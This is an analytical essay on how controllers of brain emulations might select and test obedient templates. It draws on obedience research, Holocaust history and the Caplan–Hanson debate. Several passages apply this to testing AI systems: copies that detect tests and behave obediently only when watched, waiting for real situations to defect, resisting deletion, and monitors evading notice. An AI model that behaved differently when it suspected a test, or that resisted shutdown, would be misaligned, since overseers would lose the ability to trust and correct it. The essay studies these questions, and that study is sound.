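Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) compared such predictions with behaviour at a Dutch university. An experimenter asked 149 students to help him recruit other students for a study of sensory deprivation, in which people spend a long time unable to see or hear. He made clear that the study was risky and that he meant to hide the risks. The students had to write an enthusiastic message about it. They could also report him by putting a form in the ethics committee's mailbox.

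Of the 149 students, 77% wrote the message, 14% refused and 9% reported him. When the researchers asked 138 other students what they would do, only 4% expected to obey. If the second group would have behaved like the first, at least 76% of those who expected not to obey were wrong. Controllers would therefore lose most of the obedient candidates if they rejected everyone who said they would refuse.

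In the experiment mentioned earlier, standard personality measures did not pick out those who complied. But Fischer (2024) notes in *The role of personality in whistleblowing* that some of the correlations were medium-sized, though not statistically significant. Only about 14 students reported the experimenter. Their average score on a trait would have had to differ from that of the obedient students by nearly 0.6 standard deviations to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful difference.

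*On the dynamics of disobedience* (2017) describes a similar experiment that Bocchiaro and Zimbardo later ran with 600 students in Palermo, 100 in each version. This time the experimenter said that earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated, that he had not let some of them stop, and that his career mattered more to him than a person's safety.

| Version | Refused to write the message |
|---|---|
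| Student faces the request alone | 21% |
| Experimenter mentions that the previous student refused | 26% |
| Student has just refused an unethical request from a professor | 42% |
| Experimenter also asks the student to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Two other students in the room refuse | 76% |
| Student only reads about the situation | 86% said they would refuse |

Some of these refusals had little to do with conscience. One student thought the research was valuable but refused because of the meetings. Two others said they had been ready to write the message until the women beside them objected. Controllers who studied refusers to learn the signs of conscience would be studying these people too.

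The Palermo students who refused scored lower on right-wing authoritarianism. The published statistics imply a correlation of about 0.17, or about 0.21 after correcting for the yes-or-no outcome. Under the threshold model used earlier for conscientiousness, the most authoritarian of 1,000 students would have about a 94% chance of writing the message when alone, compared with 79% for an unselected student. If two people beside them refused, the chances would be about 49% and 24%. Even these figures may be too high, because the students filled in the questionnaire after making their choice, which may have affected their answers.

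Asking about moral values may not help much either. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) found that people who valued fairness more than loyalty said they were more willing to report wrongdoing. But writing an essay in favour of one value or the other changed how willing people said they were, so a candidate's answer might not last. People who had reported real wrongdoing said fairness had mattered more to them than loyalty, but they were explaining a decision they had already made. According to Chicago Booth Review, 150 workers in a later survey by the same researchers were poor at predicting how much loyalty and concern for others matter in whistleblowing.

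*Can religion motivate people to blow the whistle?* describes an experiment in which each participant was the only witness to someone cheating on an IQ test. Intrinsic religiosity (valuing faith for its own sake) did not significantly predict who reported the cheating either.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

In July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp gave the nearly 500 men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 their orders for Józefów, a village in Poland. They were to send Jewish men of working age to a camp and shoot the Jewish women, children and old people. Most of the policemen were middle-aged reservists from Hamburg. Trapp, in tears, offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. The others went ahead, and by the end of the day the battalion had shot about 1,500 people.

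The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed these events in *Ordinary Men* (1992), mainly from statements that former members gave to prosecutors about twenty years later. He estimates that between 10% and 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads either avoided shooting or stopped after killing people.

It is hard to see how anyone could have picked out these men beforehand. Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann, who refused outright, belonged to the Nazi Party. He later explained that he had a prosperous family business and did not need promotion, whereas the company commanders were young career policemen who wanted to get ahead. Most of the others who stopped spoke of physical revulsion and mentioned no moral principle. A questionnaire about principles might have missed them as well as Buchmann.

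The men's explanations may be incomplete. A man who told a prosecutor that he had stopped because the killing was wrong would have implied that his comrades could have stopped too, so it was safer to admit to revulsion.

Browning argues that most of the men took part in the killing because they felt pressure to conform, deferred to authority and worried about their careers, and that many saw refusing as weak or cowardly. Daniel Goldhagen objected in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that they killed because they hated Jews and thought the killing was right. He also thought Browning relied too much on the statements of men who wanted to excuse themselves. Browning replied that the battalion's 14 men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up under Nazi rule, seem to have behaved much like the Germans, although little evidence about them survives.

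The disagreement between Browning and Goldhagen affects what controllers could learn from Józefów. If Browning is right, many people will carry out an order that repels them, and a candidate's moral objections are a poor predictor of refusal. If Goldhagen is right, most of the battalion had no moral objection to the order. Their obedience would then show little about how people act when an order violates their conscience, and controllers would do better to ask what a candidate believes about the victims. Nobody recorded the men's beliefs before the massacre, so neither historian can show which beliefs would have identified the dozen who stepped forward.

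### Rescuers of Jews

For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe and 126 people who had not. The rescuers more often felt responsible for people outside their family and community. They remembered parents who explained rules instead of enforcing them with beatings, and who put less emphasis on obedience.

Controllers could ask candidates about their upbringing, but it is uncertain how much the answers would reveal. By the time they were interviewed, the rescuers had known for about forty years that they had risked their lives for others. That knowledge may have changed how they described themselves and remembered their parents.

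Many people who rescued Jews from the Nazis were not rebellious by temperament. *The Altruistic Personality*, by Samuel and Pearl Oliner, found that about half of the rescuers it studied first helped because a group whose rules they accepted, such as a church or a resistance network, expected it of them. Someone who hides a family because a priest asks might pass most tests of obedience.

The sociologists Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the Oliners' interviews in *The Importance of Being Asked* (2000). About two-thirds of the rescuers had first helped after someone asked them to, and people who had been asked were much more likely to have helped. This suggests that opportunity mattered a lot. But fugitives and their friends presumably went to people they expected to say yes, so they may have recognised something in the rescuers' characters that a questionnaire would miss.

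If opportunity did matter this much, a clean record is very weak evidence that someone would not refuse. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 would hide a fugitive if asked, but fugitives ask only 50 people, chosen at random. Five of those 50 would help and become known as rescuers. Of the other 995 people, 95 would have helped if asked. Avoiding known rescuers would cut the controllers' risk of choosing someone who would hide a fugitive only from 10% to about 9.5%.

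### Refusal in the laboratory

Caspar's research group studies refusal as it happens. It uses the term "prosocial disobedience" for refusing an order so as to spare someone harm. Its experiments are much like Le and Caspar's in Ghent, with recorded orders to give mild shocks.

Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama (2022), in *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context*, tested 144 students of Rwandan descent born after the 1994 genocide, half in Rwanda and half in Belgium. The students in Belgium refused 36% of orders to give a shock, compared with less than 4% in Rwanda, where only ten of the 72 students ever refused.

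The students in Rwanda scored higher on deference to authority, which may explain part of the difference. Many of them also said they wanted to help the researchers, and they live under a very different political system. Whatever the cause, controllers who developed a test in one country could easily misjudge candidates from another.

The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp, focusing on midfrontal theta, a rhythm that tends to strengthen when people pay attention to a sound or face a conflict between two choices. People with more theta after hearing an order to shock refused less often (correlation of -0.26), perhaps because they were paying more attention to the authority. People with more theta just before pressing the shock button refused more often (0.30), perhaps because obeying troubled them.

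Both correlations come from pooling the two groups, which differed in theta as well as in refusal. Even if theta were unrelated to refusal within each group, the published differences between the groups would produce a correlation of roughly -0.22 for theta after the order, which is most of the reported figure, and about 0.15 for theta before the button press. Theta after the order may therefore do little more than distinguish the students in Rwanda from those in Belgium.

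In a model that combined seven measures, how responsible people felt for their actions was most strongly linked to refusal. But, as in Ghent, they rated their responsibility only after the last shock. Caspar and colleagues also advise against inferring how people would behave in real life from an experiment with mild shocks.

The table compares the Belgian civilians and officer cadets whom the group tested in a brain scanner, in two runs each.

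| | Civilians | Officer cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 56 | 53 |
| Refused more than 90% of the orders to shock | 14 | 6 |
| Refused at least 10%, in each run | 75% and 71% | 62% and 66% |
| Correlation between refusing and feeling bad about the shocks, in each run | Not significant | 0.47 and 0.59 |
| Who received five cents for each shock | The participant | A charity |

Six cadets refused nearly every harmful order, even though they had chosen a military career and the academy had accepted and trained them. But the researchers had told them they could refuse, whereas a real superior could have punished them for it. Refusing also took money from a charity, so a cadet could have had a moral reason to give the shocks.

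Every cadet refused at least once, but this is weak evidence that all of them had moral objections. The shock and no-shock buttons swapped sides at random, so one refusal in 160 orders could be a slip. It could also come from boredom or curiosity.

Guilt was correlated with refusal among the cadets but not among the civilians. Tricoche and colleagues suggest that moral reasons are enough for civilians to refuse, whereas soldiers also need an emotional push. If so, controllers might look for soldiers who rarely feel guilty, but selecting civilians this way might not make any difference. However, participants rated their feelings after the session, so a cadet who had refused 150 orders may have reported guilt because it fit with what he had done.

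The civilian study came closer to a real forecast, because participants filled in questionnaires at home one or two weeks before the scan. The questions covered authoritarianism, moral values, empathy, resistance to peer pressure and traits such as psychopathy. According to *When the brain says “No!”*, only one measure significantly predicted refusal. People who saw money as a source of power and prestige refused less often. Since they earned money for each shock, they may have been motivated more by the payment than by the orders.

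Authoritarianism was correlated with obedience in Palermo and in Le and Caspar's study in Ghent, but it did not significantly predict refusal here. With 56 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant, so the result is only a small reason to doubt the earlier findings.

### Correlates and predictors of refusal

A correlate of refusal is anything that tends to occur along with it. A predictor must also be measurable beforehand, and it must work on people outside the group in which researchers found it. For example, people sweat when they run for a bus, but checking who is sweating at breakfast will not show who will run for a bus that evening.

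The strongest correlation between brain activity and how often people refused in the civilian study was 0.65. It was in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is active when people think about what others think. The more often people refused, the more active this region was when they decided to obey an order to shock someone, compared with when they decided to refuse one.

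Activity in this region may help people to resist orders. But someone who refuses 75 orders out of 80 gives only five shocks, and may think harder about each because it is unusual. In that case the habit of refusing would produce the brain activity. The researchers accept that the link could run in either direction. They also checked whether activity after one shock predicted the person's response to the next order, and found nothing significant, though they had few suitable trials.

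The researchers needed people who had both obeyed and refused at least five times, so that they could compare the two. This excluded anyone who obeyed every order, the kind of person controllers would most want to recognise.

The signals also differed between groups. Among the cadets, refusal was linked to activity in the right temporoparietal junction, near the back of the head, and in the anterior insula, which is involved in emotion. It had no significant link to the region most strongly correlated with refusal in civilians. A test that controllers built from the civilian scans would have examined the wrong region in the cadets.

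Even a reliable signal from a scan might add little, because the researchers had to give each person dozens of orders to obtain it and had already seen how often that person refused. People generally behaved similarly in both runs, so counting refusals in the first run would have predicted refusals in the second fairly well. A scan would be worth doing only if it predicted them better than that count.

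To show that a test identifies people who will not refuse, researchers would have to fix the pass mark in advance, test new people, and then see what they do when given a seriously wrong order. If 300 people passed and all of them obeyed, the researchers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of those who pass would refuse. Each scanner study had fewer than 60 participants and ordered them only to give a mild shock. Controllers might be able to read a running emulation's internal state in far more detail than a scanner allows, but they would still have to check what behavior its signals predict.

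### Noticing harm, judging it wrong and acting

To refuse an order out of conscience, a person has to notice that it will harm someone, judge that carrying it out would be wrong, and act on that judgment. A test can detect one of these steps and miss the others.

Many people who obey notice the harm. The Belgian civilians rated the shocks they gave under orders at 587 on average, on a scale from 0 (not painful at all) to 1,000 (very painful). Their ratings were not significantly related to how often they refused. Controllers would have learned little about this group by testing whether candidates recognise pain.

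Judging an order wrong doesn't guarantee that someone will refuse it either. Most of the Palermo students who only read about the request said they would refuse it, and gave moral reasons, but only 21% of those who faced it alone refused. Major Trapp wept over the order to kill the Jews of Józefów but still passed it on to his men.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidates notice the harm in an order, 720 of those 900 judge the order wrong, and 216 of those 720 refuse it. If controllers could detect and reject everyone who judged the order wrong, they would avoid all 216 refusers. They would also reject 504 people who would have obeyed, and only 280 candidates would remain.

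Of those 280, 100 obeyed only because they had not noticed the harm. If they later saw it and reacted as the others did, 24 of them would refuse. A template chosen at random from the 280 would then have about a 9% chance of refusing, even though the controllers' test of moral judgment had worked perfectly. The risk would be highest in work where copies meet the people they harm.

If controllers used a test of behaviour instead, they would keep the 504 people who think the order is wrong but carry it out. These people may obey only because of fear, embarrassment or the lack of an ally. Copies of such a person could serve for years without refusing. If one copy then refused in front of the others, the others would have an ally and might refuse too.

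## Testing copies instead of predicting from the person

Controllers who could run emulations could scan several candidates, give copies of each a staged version of the order they want obeyed, and choose as the template someone whose copies carried it out. This would tell them more than a questionnaire or any other test of a living person, but mainly about how the copies respond to orders and circumstances like the ones staged. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so every claim here about copies rests on argument rather than observation. The evidence comes from experiments on people and from statistical methods used in medicine and software testing.

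### What copying adds to a test

Repeating Milgram's experiment on a living person would show little, because the person would already know that the shocks were fake. A saved scan does not change when a copy of it runs, so controllers could test several copies, each facing its situation for the first time. They could put one copy in a room with the experimenter, leave another alone, and seat a third beside two colleagues who refuse. The results would show whether the same person obeys in all three settings, which Milgram's experiments could not show.

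Testing copies would also make weak predictors more useful. If only 10% of people would obey an order, and a questionnaire correlates with obedience at 0.34, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates has about a 42% chance of obeying under the threshold model used earlier. If the controllers scanned the five highest scorers and tested copies of each, the chance that at least one would obey is about 90%, compared with 41% for five people picked at random. But the controllers would need five people willing to undergo a scan that destroys the brain, and would have no use for most of them afterwards.

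Shulman suggests three ways to learn what copies are loyal to: exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations, and direct observation of the emulation software. He does not describe the tests. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which examines whether advanced AI could keep an institution's values fixed for millions of years, gives more detail, using copies of a human as an analogy for testing an AI system. Testers could hold thousands of separate conversations with copies of one person, some relaxed and some very stressful. They could drug some copies and leave others in different surroundings for years. They could also train software to recognise from brain activity when the person is lying.

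According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the conversations and simulations alone should give an excellent understanding of a person's goals and behaviour. That is plausible for behaviour the testers can provoke. The paper also warns that some kinds of testing on human minds would raise severe ethical problems.

Caplan argued in a 2016 blog post that employers would have excellent information about ems' true abilities. An employer could test a few dozen copies whose survival depended on doing well, and so find out what the worker was capable of. The employer could then threaten every later copy with horrible pain if it did worse. (Caplan thinks ems would not really be conscious.)

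Ability is easier to prove than obedience. If one copy translates a treaty in an hour, the person can do it. But controllers want to know whether the person ever refuses an order, and one obedient copy shows only that the person obeys at least sometimes. Controllers could also restart a copy until it happened to comply, but this differs from selection because it gets work out of someone who may refuse.

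### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a person refuses a fraction *p* of orders of some kind, and each test is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no refusal in *n* tests is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest refusal rate that fits a clean run reasonably well, statisticians look for the *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

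After 300 tests without a refusal, the 95% upper bound on the refusal rate is about 3/300, or 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Someone who refused 1% of orders would have about a one in twenty chance of getting through all 300 tests without refusing.

Testing a few dozen copies would show much less. If 36 copies obeyed, the person might still refuse up to 8% of such orders. If controllers gave a million copies one order a day, even a 1% refusal rate would mean 10,000 refusals daily. To lower the upper bound on the refusal rate to one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a refusal. That many tests would be impossible with living people but might be feasible with copies.

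Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a drug may still cause a side effect that nobody in a trial suffered, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. Controllers would have to ask the same questions about their tests.

### Why 300 copies may be worth ten tests

The 3/*n* rule fails if the tests are not independent, and tests on copies of one mind usually would not be. If 30 identical copies face the same scene and the software contains no randomness, all 30 will do the same thing, so the controllers learn no more than they would from testing one. Littenberg and MacLean (2006) note in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* that when everyone in a surveyed group is identical, measuring a second member adds no information.

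Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 when members of a group are no more alike than members of different groups and 1 when they are identical. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the usual correction, which is to divide the total number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1) × the correlation, where *m* is the number of tests in each group. The table applies this correction, as a rough guide, to 300 copies that all obey, with 30 in each of ten scenes.

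| Correlation between copies in the same scene | Independent tests the 300 are worth | Upper bound on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.0185 | 195 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The second row uses the median correlation that Littenberg and MacLean found across 112 characteristics of patients who shared a medical practice. Copies of one mind would probably be far more correlated. The controllers could not measure that correlation from tests in which no copy refused, because the results would not vary.

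Testers would do better to stage 300 different scenes with one copy in each. But if one team wrote all 300, the scenes would probably all have the same gaps.

Engineers face this problem when they test safety software. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies a nuclear power plant's protection system, using a model in which one failure can make the next more likely. If the same model is applied to obedience, someone who refuses 1% of orders has a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests, meaning they obey every order. If each refusal has a 90% chance of being followed by another, refusals come in long runs, so most series of 300 tests contain none, and the chance of passing rises to 73%. If a refusal is always followed by another, the chance is 99%, however many tests the controllers add.

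Salako and Zhao also show that more passed tests can eventually reduce a sceptical engineer's confidence. A very long run without failure may suggest that the tests are too easy, or that nobody is noticing the failures. This is a worst case, because their method assumes the most pessimistic beliefs that fit what the engineer has said. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they add that seeing a few failures can sometimes justify more confidence than seeing no failures.

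Controllers could partly guard against easy tests by running the same scenes on copies of people who had refused similar orders in life. If those copies obeyed too, a candidate's obedience in these scenes would mean little.

### Orders nobody staged

Even independent tests limit the estimated refusal rate only for the kind of order the testers chose. In the first version of Milgram's experiment, for example, all 40 men pressed every switch up to 300 volts, a total of 800 presses without a refusal. Treated as independent tests, those presses would put the refusal rate below about 0.4%. Then the learner pounded on the wall, and five of the 40 men (12.5%) refused the next order.

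The 800 presses were not independent, since each man made 20 of them. But one press from each of 800 men would have been no better a guide to what men do after the learner protests, because none of them would have heard a protest. The controllers' bound would fail in the same way if they tested copies by staging the arrest of strangers and later ordered a copy to arrest someone the template had loved.

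Controllers could stage that arrest too if they thought of it. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends running far more tests of rare, high-stakes situations than of ordinary ones. This would help with crises that the controllers can foresee. But a regime's orders may become more extreme in ways its leaders do not expect, and the controllers cannot test how copies would respond to orders that nobody has imagined.

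### Copies that suspect a test

A copy might obey a staged order because it thinks nobody is really being hurt, and there is some evidence that people do this. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* reports an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed the learner was in pain gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. If belief made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1% of the time.

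Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris, however, report in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* that Milgram's obedient and disobedient participants said they had believed in the experiment to a very similar degree. Both findings could be right if doubters gave slightly higher shocks in most versions of the experiment. Both also rely on what participants said afterwards, some of which may be excuses. If Murata's pattern reflects real doubt, staged tests would make candidates look more obedient than they are.

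*AGI and Lock-in* offers a partial answer. Testers who are at least as capable as the copy should be able to spot and remove any clue that would give the test away. However, they cannot produce every situation. A long war, with years of consistent news and letters from people the template knew, would take a great deal of resources to fake. A copy that wanted to disobey could wait for such a situation, as could the copy of a candidate who had planned sabotage before the scan.

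A copy's suspicion that it is being tested would do the controllers no harm if it were equally strong during real work. A copy that obeys because any order might be a test will also obey real orders. But the controllers would then depend on keeping the copy in doubt, and a copy used as a soldier might treat a genuine warning as another exercise.

Even people who believe an order is real may obey for reasons that apply only in the test. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, Caspar asked volunteers why they had obeyed orders to give real shocks. "For science" came up 31 times out of 70. Others said the pain was tolerable, and one had agreed to inflict only what they would have accepted themselves. A template that obeyed for those reasons could pass thousands of laboratory tests and still refuse to hurt a prisoner badly for a secret police force.

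### What a copy learns about itself

The person chosen as a template has never experienced being a copy. When the first copy wakes, it may learn that its body is gone, that it belongs to someone, and that its owner can delete it. No experiment shows how a person would react to this news. Some people might give up and comply, while others might turn permanently against their owners.

The controllers could test this risk unusually well because everything they told the test copy would be true. If they told every test copy about its position and then gave it orders, they would at least see its first reaction. If they hid the truth during testing, they would learn less about how working copies would react to discovering it later.

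A working copy might learn that its owners had frightened, drugged or deleted thousands of earlier copies to approve it. The controllers could run a final round of tests in which they tell copies about this, but later copies might discover those tests too.

The template's expectations before the scan also matter, because copies of a volunteer who expected fair treatment would have a grievance if their owners enslaved them. In his Overcoming Bias reply to Shulman, Hanson suggests that ems could agree to the terms of their lives before they are created, including that life ends when they can no longer pay for it. Such an agreement might make copies more willing to accept hard conditions, provided the controllers kept to it. If the controllers broke it, every copy would remember what had been agreed, and a test in which the controllers kept the agreement would not show how copies would react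 to a breach.

A copy in charge of real weapons may also have more reason to refuse an order than a copy in a staged test, because refusing could save a city or bring down the government. A person who puts up with small wrongs might refuse when that much is at stake, though nobody has measured how many people would. The controllers could stage the same choice, but the test would work only if the copy believed the city was real.

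### Reading the software

Controllers could also look inside the running copy. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests checking whether a system is trying to work out if it is being tested, which would be a warning sign. With good enough tools, testers might even change its beliefs directly to make it certain the situation was real.

This would solve much of the problem of suspicion, but it requires knowing which pattern of activity amounts to a particular belief. Researchers could in principle build an emulation by copying a brain's wiring without knowing this. The Belgian scanner studies also found that the brain signals linked to refusal differed between civilians and officer cadets.

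Copies would make the research easier, because testers could run one person through thousands of scenes and compare the brain activity before obeying with the activity before refusing. But the candidate they most wanted would never refuse in a test, so they would have nothing to compare. They would have to use the brain activity that comes before refusal in other people and hope that it meant the same thing in the candidate.

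### Short lives for copies

A copy may pass every test on its first day, but its values may change later. *AGI and Lock-in* lists several things that change people's values, including hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new facts or arguments. An emulation need not go hungry or grow old, but it would still meet other people and encounter new facts and arguments.

Shulman proposes to keep replacing working copies with fresh ones, which is a strong answer to the problem of gradual change. If every copy works for one day, the controllers need to know only how the person behaves over one day, and they can find out with one-day tests. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the same argument for resetting AI systems often.

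But Hanson points out that relying on brief copies of a single em could greatly reduce innovation. Some jobs also need longer memories. For these jobs, *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that other systems with less context supervise the worker and frequently re-test it. It separately proposes guarding against effectively random changes in values by having many systems judge a decision independently and following the majority. If three copies each had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, at least two would go wrong only 0.03% of the time, but a vote would not protect against an objection that all three share.

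Frequent replacement also requires every copy to accept deletion. Shulman assumes that members of his superorganisms would consent, and says that people concerned for themselves would rather escape. Here, too, the controllers could run an honest test, because they really would delete the test copies. But if 3,000 copies accepted deletion without resistance, the upper bound on the resistance rate would still be 0.1%, even if the tests were independent. With a million deletions a day, up to 1,000 copies might resist daily.

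### Monitoring minds that run faster than their owners

Peter McCluskey, who had reviewed Hanson's book on brain emulations, objected in a comment on Caplan's post that owners would know much less about their workers than Caplan supposed, because emulations could run much faster than humans. He estimated that if a human owner checked on the workers once a day, an ordinary emulation would experience three or four years between checks, and a top manager would experience millennia. He compared the ordinary worker's position to that of sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago.

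His figures depend on how fast ems would run, which nobody knows, but the objection requires only that ems run much faster than humans. McCluskey accepted that tests could reveal a worker's abilities if tasks stayed much the same for long periods of the em's time. He thought a company under close human control would be too static to compete with one whose managers had more freedom. He also asked what would stop ems from founding their own company and growing rich before humans could react.

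Fresh copies would not fully solve this problem. At 1,000 times human speed, an eight-hour shift lasts about 29 seconds, so 3,000 shifts could follow one another between daily checks. Each copy would have little time to change its values, but it might leave plans and instructions for the next, and by evening the copies could be dealing with a situation in which the controllers had never tested them.

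The controllers could use other emulations as supervisors, running at the same speed as the workers. Supervisors from the same template would probably sympathise with any refusal, and to use a different person the controllers would need to find and test a second obedient template. Running the copies at human speed would let people watch them directly, which might suit a ruler who cared more about control than output and had no faster rival.

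## Whether choosing docile people costs competence

Controllers would want copies that are good at their jobs as well as obedient. How much ability they must give up depends on why the template obeys. Conscientious people tend to do their jobs better than average, people without scruples tend to do them somewhat worse, and there is little direct evidence about people who are simply docile. Selecting for both ability and obedience also means accepting less of each, even if they are unrelated.

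### Caplan's robot-like workers

Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson argued about docility in blog posts in the summer of 2016, after Hanson published *The Age of Em*. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a small number of people, and uses what economists and psychologists know about humans to work out how the copies would live. Caplan objected in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. He argued that these ems would be too docile to pose a serious threat to humanity.

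Caplan (2016) argued that no standard theory covers whom employers would copy, and that if he is right about whom they would choose, at least 90% of the book's details are wrong. After Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, Caplan did so in *Hanson's Predictions* and lowered the figure to 80%. He expected ems to be upset mainly by doing a bad job for their owners, to have little personality in the human sense, and to form no groups of their own. By Hanson's count, half of Caplan's disagreements with those pages came from the assumption that ems would be robot-like.

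Caplan argued in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on frightening them into compliance. Slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason, and copying someone who is already docile would achieve the same result faster.

The saving is real, but the example doesn't show how much ability an owner would give up for it. Owners sent slaves to breakers to keep using them, which suggests they valued the work of people who weren't docile. Breaking failed with some people. Frederick Douglass's owner sent him to a breaker in Maryland, but Douglass fought the man, later escaped and became a leader of the movement against slavery.

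Caplan's ideal worker also combines humility, hard work, lack of a personal life and willingness to serve. If employers wanted someone in the top tenth for each of these four traits, and the traits were unrelated, only one person in 10,000 would qualify. The traits are probably somewhat correlated, so more people would qualify than that. But employers would still have to find someone outstanding at the job among the few who did.

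Caplan adds that fear can motivate even complex work, as long as workers can't quit. His example in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed and built a bomb quickly. He thinks slave owners often also used rewards because they didn't know how much each slave could produce. An owner who threatened to kill everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90% of the slaves. Owners of ems would know what each worker could do, so they could set demanding targets without punishing workers for missing impossible ones.

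The Soviet example is a poor argument for choosing docile people, because Stalin's government chose its physicists for their ability. If fear gets good work out of brilliant, independent people, owners have less reason to look for docile ones. Fear may also explain only part of the physicists' success, since Soviet spies had supplied details of the American bomb. Nor did fear produce lasting loyalty in everyone, as Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, became one of the government's best-known critics.

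### Hanson's replies

Hanson accepts that ems may be somewhat more submissive than workers today. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he points out that people have already varied a lot in how submissive they are. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and modern employees accept far more open ranking at work than most foragers would have. He doubts only that employers would go to the extreme Caplan describes. He thinks the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not motivated by threats of pain.

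In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson says that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like. None of the dozens of articles on worker productivity he used in writing his book claimed that robot-like workers did best. He asked Caplan for sources, and Caplan explained his reasoning at greater length but did not cite such a study.

Hanson's acquaintances are weak evidence, because successful people are unrepresentative. Suppose that ability and docility are unrelated in the whole population, that each helps a career equally, and that the half of people with the highest combined total succeed. Among the successful, ability and docility would then have a correlation of about -0.47, because some people would have risen mainly through ability and others mainly by pleasing the boss. Someone who knew only successful people would wrongly conclude that the two rarely go together.

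Hanson has better arguments against removing people's ordinary mental habits. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander suggested in a review of the book that employers would drug and alter ems until they thought only about the task. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks make people more productive, apparently whatever their motivation, and that a wandering mind helps them notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to their immediate tasks also often lose out to those who build relationships. These are good reasons to expect ems to keep human personalities, but weaker reasons to expect employers to avoid docile people, who also take breaks, daydream and make friends.

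Hanson also argues that neither research on hiring nor research on slavery puts much emphasis on docility. The hiring research is useful because employers would have noticed if docile staff were far more productive. But employers can dismiss someone who refuses an order, and they rarely give orders that many people would find seriously wrong. Controllers who planned to give such orders would have more reason to select for docility than most employers do.

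His evidence on slavery is less helpful, because he reports in his review of the subject on Overcoming Bias that he found no data on docility. But the prices he summarises suggest that buyers cared about something close to it. In the American South, they paid more for slaves whose sellers guaranteed that they would not run away. They paid less when the owner had chosen to sell than when the owner had been forced to, perhaps because they suspected that a willing seller was getting rid of someone troublesome. Buyers also paid more for craft skills, so they seem to have wanted both skill and something like docility.

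The review was also hasty. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Bradley Hansen, 2016) points out that the review put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, when the figure ranged from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. Hansen's corrections don't concern docility, but they are a reason to trust the review less on the rest of the research.

Hanson also uses the finding that docility correlates with neuroticism and low openness as well as agreeableness. He says that neurotic people are less productive, that agreeableness helps in most jobs, and that the effect of openness depends on the job. The loss of competence could be small, however, because multiplying two weak correlations gives a weaker one. Suppose, with invented figures, that docility correlates at 0.4 with neuroticism, neuroticism correlates at -0.15 with job performance, and docility affects performance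 in no other way. The correlation between docility and performance would then be only -0.06. The most docile person in 1,000 would perform about 0.19 standard deviations below average, which is better than about 42% of people.

The larger loss of competence would come from docility itself. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson argues that docility is a handicap for workers who need to be creative, think carefully, take the initiative or persuade others. This is plausible, because someone who gives way easily will find it hard to win an argument or defend an unpopular idea. The handicap matters much more for a general or an engineer than for a prison guard.

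The same post argues that docility would be worth so much only if ems often rebelled at great cost. In that case, slaves would be a bad bargain, whether owners put up with the rebellions or had to choose extremely docile people to prevent them. Free workers would usually be better.

But even a rare rebellion can matter a great deal. Suppose a ruler thinks copies of an able but independent person have a 10% chance of overthrowing him, and that he would then lose everything. He would do equally well on average with copies of a docile person who produced 10% less and never rebelled. If he feared losing power more than he valued extra output, he would give up more than 10% of output to avoid the risk. Hanson's dilemma therefore applies more strongly in a competitive market than to such a ruler.

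### Obedience through conscientiousness

Controllers might get obedience from a trait that also improves work, a possibility neither economist considered. Conscientiousness is the personality trait most strongly linked to job performance, according to a review that Stewart-Williams summarises in *Personality at Work*. Contestants on the French game show who scored higher on conscientiousness also gave stronger shocks.

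If conscientiousness correlates at 0.21 with job performance and 0.34 with obedience, as given earlier, the most conscientious of 1,000 people would on average be about 0.68 standard deviations above the mean in performance and 1.10 in obedience. That person would be better at the job than about 75% of people. Controllers who chose this way would not have to trade competence for obedience, although someone who wanted the best possible worker could do much better with other tests.

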